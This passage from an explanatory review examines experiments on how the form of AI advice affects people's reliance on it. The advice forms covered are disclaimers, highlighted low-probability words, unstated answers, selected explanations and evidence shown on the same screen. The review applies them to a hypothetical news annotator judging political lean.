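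Kim and colleagues suggest that tools could highlight contradictions in a model's explanations. Their experiment can't show how much correct advice people would reject as a result, because none of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction. Highlighting wouldn't help Ana, because the model's argument for Right has no contradictions.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and unstated answers

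Bo and colleagues compared three other changes to the form of advice. Their participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for good answers at both stages. The researchers chose the advice so that people saw both good and bad recommendations.

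The control group saw a recommended answer and a short explanation. The second group saw the same advice, followed by a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the whole context. For the third group, the researchers highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned low probabilities, using red for those below about 37 percent and pink for those between about 37 and 61 percent. The fourth group saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it. For the jars, this was a calculation without its last step.

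About 100 people in each group completed the experiment. The table shows how often they followed advice that disagreed with their first answer. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as following it.

| | LSAT, helpful advice | LSAT, unhelpful advice | Jars, helpful advice | Jars, unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
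| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

"Unhelpful" includes wrong advice given to someone who was already wrong, so these figures cover more cases than relative self-reliance does.

On the LSAT questions, people followed unhelpful advice much less often when it highlighted words or left the answer unstated. They also seem to have followed helpful advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of helpful to unhelpful advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62. No change significantly improved this ratio on the jar task. Leaving out the last step made people ignore both good and bad advice, perhaps because many didn't think the sum was worth finishing.

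The evidence that a one-sentence disclaimer helps is thin. The researchers made 36 comparisons with the control group and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so about two should look significant by chance alone. The disclaimer's result only just passed the threshold (p = 0.04). Overall accuracy didn't differ detectably between the groups on either task. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times, while Ana would see it with all forty of her snippets. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

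The effects on confidence also differed by task. On the LSAT questions, people gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. This gap was significant by itself only in the highlighting group, even though highlighting was meant to convey doubt. In the disclaimer group, people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was bad. On the jars, only the group with unstated answers gained more confidence from right decisions than from wrong ones.

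Highlighting also led people to rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. One reason may be that a model can give a word a low probability just because several other words would have fitted equally well. Readers who don't know this will take red highlighting to mean that the claim is doubtful, and the researchers hadn't explained how they chose the words to highlight.

The disclaimer added little time. Highlighting slowed people somewhat, and on the jars, leaving the answer unstated nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first answer. The extra time didn't reliably improve decisions.

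### Choosing which reasons to show

A tool could also choose its reasons to suit the case and the person using it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, tried this with predictions of whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A conventional program made the predictions, getting 76 percent right on income and 62 percent on reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of each fact in the profile, such as how education might have affected the prediction.

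In a first experiment, participants saw all these analyses at once, saw them one by one in random order, or saw only the prediction. Accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly across these conditions. The researchers then used the responses to build a model of how each analysis changes people's decisions.

Their selection method starts by choosing a target answer. It combines the program's prediction with an estimate of what a person would answer alone, since earlier research had found such combinations more accurate than either. It then scores each analysis by how much it should move the person towards the target:

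immediate gain = log(chance of the target answer after reading ÷ chance before reading)

If an analysis is expected to raise the chance from 40 to 60 percent, the gain is log(1.5), or about 0.41. If it is expected to lower the chance from 40 to 30 percent, the gain is about −0.29. The method also accounts for what later analyses could add. After each analysis, the person clicks to agree or disagree, and the method updates its estimate. It stops when no remaining analysis would help.

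This often meant showing people reasons to doubt a prediction that was likely to be wrong. For income predictions, the first analysis supported the program's prediction in 59 percent of cases where it was right and 25 percent of cases where it was wrong.

In the second experiment, with 844 participants, people who saw selected analyses agreed with wrong predictions less often than any other group that had the program's help, and they did not reject significantly more correct ones. They also read fewer analyses, about 3 instead of 4.9 on the income task and 2.5 instead of 4.7 on the reoffending task. Accuracy improved less consistently, and on the reoffending task Li and colleagues report no significant gain over people who saw the prediction without any analysis.

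This is the best result of any remedy here, but the method would be hard to use for political leaning because it needs a target that is more reliable than both the annotator and the model. An editor would have to train that target on some set of labels, and it would then steer annotators towards whatever standard those labels reflect. A biased target would push all the annotators in the same direction, and if the target were reliable enough, the editor might as well record its labels and skip the annotators.

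Li and colleagues found it fairly easy to steer people's decisions, and they warn that someone could use the same method to make judges harsher towards a particular group.

### Reading the evidence at the moment of decision

Few people clicked on Theta's links, but people may read evidence if it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the advice. Their 208 participants judged eight claims from fact-checking sites such as Snopes. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

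This time, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In early trial sessions, people had read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI, and the researchers had to redesign the task to draw attention back to it. Warren and colleagues think people checked the evidence more because it was close at hand, though people may also take more care when they believe they are checking facts.

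Participants accepted 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. They sent the other 27 percent of right verdicts for unnecessary research. They told right verdicts from wrong ones far better than people in the Delaware news study, who, when they disagreed with GPT-4o, followed it about equally often whether or not its label matched the reference. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Participants could also turn down a verdict without committing to the opposite one, which Ana can't do when she has to enter a label. The session took about 30 minutes for eight claims, including instructions and a questionnaire.

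One group saw explanations of the model's verdict, another saw explanations of its certainty, and a third saw neither. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted right or wrong verdicts. Explanations reduced reading. In the two groups that saw them, 55 to 57 percent of participants opened all the documents, compared with 83 percent in the third group. Reading less did no visible harm, perhaps because the explanations referred to specific passages that people could check. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

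People who trusted the AI less used the evidence more, and they also judged it by its appearance. The researchers had removed the names of its sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of quality. Annotators who see articles without the outlet's name might do the same.

Questioning the model is a poor substitute for checking evidence. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with suggested follow-ups, such as asking it why it might be wrong. They changed only 3 of 47 answers, while their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Across both rounds, people answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those cases they had checked its sources.

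### The Delaware proposals and the choice of articles to review

Wang and colleagues end their paper with recommendations, none of which they tested in the study. Experiments on other tasks give some idea of what to expect from three of the main ones.

| Proposal | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tie each reason to a quotation from the article | Warren and colleagues, with explanations that cited the evidence | No detectable change in acceptance of right or wrong verdicts, compared with no explanation |
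| Make a case for each label | Si and colleagues, with a case for true and a case for false | People did better when the model was wrong and worse when it was right |
| Display the model's uncertainty | Warren and colleagues, with a certainty percentage | People accepted 63 percent of high-certainty verdicts and 47 percent of low-certainty ones |

The evidence on quotations is incomplete because no group saw an explanation without them. A quotation would at least let Ana quickly find the words the explanation refers to. Wang and colleagues also suggest showing what change in wording would change the model's label, which would help her see how much the label depends on one phrase.

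Their suggested prompt asks the model to make a case for each label and then identify the strongest evidence. That last step could bring back the overreliance the prompt is meant to reduce, since a tired reader may skip to the model's verdict.

Displayed uncertainty needs a clear meaning. Warren and colleagues showed participants a verdict of "False" with 31 percent certainty. The percentage was based on how evenly the model's probabilities were spread, and low certainty meant only that the model was close to undecided. But because there were only two possible verdicts, a reader could reasonably take 31 percent to mean that the model had rated the claim as probably true.

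The remaining proposal is that the tool should mark an article as borderline and recommend human review when the model's confidence is below 0.65. Wang and colleagues do not explain the choice of 0.65, and its effect depends heavily on calibration, meaning how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. With three labels, the model's preferred label always has a probability of at least one third. If GPT-4o had been perfectly calibrated on the experiment's articles, where it was right 49 percent of the time, its average confidence would have been 0.49, so at least about half of its labels would have fallen below 0.65. On the wider collection of snippets, where it was right 42 percent of the time, the share would have been at least 73 percent.

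If an editor reviewed only low-confidence labels, a well-calibrated model would send most snippets to review and save little work. An overconfident model would send few, and its confident mistakes would go through unless the editor also checked a random sample of the unreviewed snippets.

Wang and colleagues also suggest flagging articles on which the model is confident but annotators disagree. This might catch some mistakes the model makes confidently, if the annotators worked without the model's advice.

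An editor who has kept the initial labels can also send every changed label to a second reader who hasn't seen the advice. In the Delaware news study, the second reader would have reviewed 51 of 372 decisions, including all 18 misleading changes. This would not correct labels that were wrong from the start.

### What Ana would see

Here is how the screen for Ana's minimum-wage snippet would change with each remedy that researchers have tested. The details are invented.

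| Remedy | On Ana's screen |
|---|---|
| Answer first | The snippet, three labels and a confidence scale. The advice appears once she has entered Center and 5. |
| Disclaimer | "Right", the model's two reasons, and a reminder to check them because it may lack context. |
| Highlighted words | "Right" and the two reasons, with "dwells on harm" in red. |
| Unstated answer | The story dwells on harm to business owners and includes no argument from supporters. No label appears. |
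| Sources only | "Right", with links to the full article and two other reports of the vote. |
| Evidence on the same screen | "Right", the two reasons, and a box that opens the rest of the article, without the outlet's name. |
| Selected reasons | One reason at a time. If the target is Center, she might first read that the cheering supporters balance the worried owners. |

Hiding the label would hardly slow her down, since both reasons obviously point to Right. If she followed the disclaimer and tried to verify the advice, she would have only the same three sentences to check it against. Red shading on "dwells on harm" might make her doubt that reason, or she might not know how to interpret it.

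Reading the rest of the article would let Ana check the claim that supporters make no argument. If the fifth paragraph quotes a cook who says the raise will cover her rent, the claim is false for the article as a whole, and Ana has a good reason to keep Center. If no supporter speaks anywhere in the article, the claim holds, and she still has to decide whether the omission makes the story lean right. This check is relevant only if the dataset is meant to describe whole articles rather than snippets.

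Ana would need more than two and a half hours to read the full articles behind all forty snippets, at about four minutes for each article of 968 words, the average length in the older AllSides collection. To save time, the tool could open the full article only when her initial label differs from the model's. At the disagreement rate in the Delaware news study, she would read about 15 articles, which would take about an hour. However, the tool would not open the article when she and the model started with the same wrong label, which happened in more than a quarter of the Delaware decisions.
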